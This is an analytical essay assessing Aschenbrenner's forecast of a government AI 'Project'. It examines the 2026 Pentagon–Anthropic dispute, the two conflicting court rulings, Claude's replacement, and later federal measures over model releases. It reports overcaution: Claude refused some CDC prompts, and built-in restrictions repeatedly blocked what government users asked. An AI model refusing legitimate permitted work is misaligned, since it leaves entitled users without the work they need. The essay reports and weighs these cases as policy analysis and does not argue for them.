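Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions are loosely worded, such as that the national security state will get involved "in one form or another". His more specific predictions, such as the merger of the labs, are easier to test. His forecast would fail if, at the end of 2028, AI was doing most AI research while the leading labs still competed, chose what to train and could refuse government work. If the labs remained separate companies under strict government rules, he would be right about state control but wrong about the merger. If AI progress stalled before then, his dates would be wrong, but his claim that the government steps in as superintelligence approaches would remain untested.

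### What contracts from 2025 can show

The 2025 agreements neither refute nor support Aschenbrenner's forecast of the Project. They came before the period his forecast covers, and both sides expected the government to buy AI in the meantime.

According to the Department of Energy's history, officials gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 in December 1941 for one method of separating uranium. Like Fermi's $6,000, this was small compared with what followed. A year later, President Roosevelt approved $500 million for the whole bomb project, which eventually cost about $2.2 billion. The department's historians write that no single decision created the project, because officials had committed themselves to it step by step.

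The contracting side can fairly answer that the country had gone to war, and that spending was rising well before Roosevelt's final approval. By contrast, the Pentagon's commitments under OpenAI's award had hardly grown by March 2026. If the government were moving toward the Project, one would expect larger commitments, joint work among the labs or new legal powers over the window. The agreements that replace the 2025 awards in mid-2027 should be more informative.

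Supporters of contracting can also argue that the government can wait to add clearances, exclusivity and secure sites to later contracts. It could write the clauses quickly, but building the sites would take much longer. Harris and Harris report that several teams were studying whether existing data centers could meet the highest security standards, and had provisionally concluded that they could not. New sites need electrical equipment that can take years to arrive, and some of the parts come only from China. The Project would need the same buildings and equipment, so a government that waited until 2028 to launch it would face the same delays.

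## What happened in 2026 when the government wanted more than its contracts gave

Supporters of contracting and supporters of Aschenbrenner's forecast disagree about whether a supplier can refuse the government, whether the government can replace a supplier that refuses, and whether it needs power over models it hasn't bought. The events of 2026 provide evidence on all three questions, much of it from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over two uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

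### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, most of which neither side contested. Anthropic gave military users a looser usage policy than the public. It let them use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks and attacks targets without a human decision. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic the July 2025 award and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance.

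In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it use the model for anything the law allows, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

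The Pentagon held that a vendor should not constrain the military beyond what the law requires. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He added in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work and had never objected to a particular military operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move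 to another vendor.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

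Lin saw a contradiction between the two threats, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and that a refusal from such a supplier would do the most harm.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

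Formal designations under two different laws followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had given reasons for them in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He also complained about its statements to the press and said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

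To explain what he meant by an approval role, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role beyond its usage policy, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation in question. Still, if Michael's account is right, an officer who needed an exception would have had to wait for Anthropic's permission.

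### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict.

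Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, but found that officials had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo tied the growing risk it posed to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

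The government replied that it would have reached the same judgment if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. According to Lawfare, officials distrusted the company and feared that hidden guardrails reflecting its private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. But government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the clause, so its refusal alone could not explain the designation.

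She also found that Anthropic could not enforce its two limits by technical means. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut the model down. To update Claude, it must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas emphasized that Anthropic trains Claude before delivery to follow a set of written principles, and that the restrictions it builds in had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering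 prospect" of overly constrained models causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Both findings can be true, because a company that cannot reach a model after delivery may still have shaped what the model will refuse. In one example from Lin's ruling, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But every AI lab shapes its models' behavior through training, so this risk alone does not distinguish Anthropic from its rivals.

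The two laws also define the risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
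| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operate or control, with or without a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a vendor that can withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not wish to sabotage anything. The majority also held that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals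 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as a defense against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026) likewise argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had different threats in mind.

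The rulings conflict on two constitutional questions: whether officials retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and whether they treated the company fairly. But neither ruling cancels the other. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were distinct actions. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it in other work.

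On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials, including former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that no other court can revisit designations under the 2018 act, so the ruling would govern every defense contractor, as Vincent reported in DefenseScoop that month. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Another appeals court had put the government's appeal against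 Lin's March order on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Supporters of contracting can say that Anthropic refused and is still a private company with its two limits intact. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to compel it under the Defense Production Act, and its revenue kept growing quickly. Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that the government did much more than take its business elsewhere. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred alarmed corporate customers contacted it. A supplier can refuse if it can absorb the losses, but a company as dependent on defense work as Lockheed might not survive them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon more power to impose such losses.

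### Replacing Claude

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei wrote that a "safety layer" reportedly included in the deal was "safety theater". He was, however, criticizing a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, later supported Anthropic in court, but both companies still joined the May agreements on classified networks.

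Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly and could find substitutes, at least for ordinary office work. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Classified military work took longer to move. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. In September, Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon later said it had finished. It still needed Anthropic during the transition, even though it had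 called the company a danger. When Hegseth announced the designation, he required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, the day after the ban. Newsweek reported that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web reported that Maven was still running Claude at the time. The phase-out period allowed this, but it shows how hard it would have been to switch suppliers immediately. Without Anthropic's cooperation, or a right to keep using models it already had, the Pentagon might have lost a tool in the middle of a war.

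Officials also continued to seek Anthropic's newest technology. On April 7, Anthropic announced a program to defend software against cyberattacks with its Mythos model. Ten days later, Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA, like the National Security Agency, had begun to deploy it. Lin asked why the government would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk, and found no explanation in the government's evidence. The government might reasonably trust a model to look for software flaws but not to run a weapon, though that would be a reason for narrower restrictions than the original ban.

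Supporters of contracting can count the replacement of Claude as a success, since the Pentagon lost its main supplier of classified AI and found others without taking over a company. Skeptics can respond that officials still went to Anthropic for Mythos. A seven-month transition would also be far more dangerous during the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects.

### Power over models the government has not bought

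In private emails, Michael and Amodei bargained over whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a question that a contract can't settle. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an article in Lawfare, discusses the limits of governing through procurement. The exceptions Anthropic sought would have applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could have done the same work with another model. Nor would the Pentagon's clause have given it any say over what Anthropic trained or released next.

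In June 2026, the administration began setting rules without negotiating them with each company. Constantin reported that a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without government approval. This addressed Michael's fear of losing a model during an operation, but only for models already in military use.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Early access could show officials what a model can do and give them time to prepare, but it could not by itself stop a company from releasing the model.

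On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Developers in India lost access overnight. Anthropic was able to restore the models on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, describes the result as licensing in practice.

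That description is plausible even though the framework is voluntary. A lab that has seen the government take a rival's best models off the market has good reason to agree when officials ask it to delay a release. But the government intervened in only two companies' releases over a few weeks, which doesn't establish a settled system. The public also can't easily check how the framework operates. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

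On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained, so the Accord's name does not show that officials are preparing for the superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

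None of these measures is a purchase or gives the government a share of a company. In June, the government took two products off the market without paying for them or owning their maker. If it can do that, it has less reason to nationalize a lab to stop a dangerous release. But the June action also undermines the claim that contracts alone are enough, because officials wanted control that no purchase had given them.

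Aschenbrenner's supporters can see the measures as early steps toward state control, taken before his forecast window opened. Supporters of contracting can reply that the withdrawn models returned within three weeks, that the Accord is voluntary, and that the labs still compete. The measures come closest to soft nationalization. They give officials influence over when a model reaches the public and how a company checks its work, but they don't merge the labs or put the government in charge of what the labs train.
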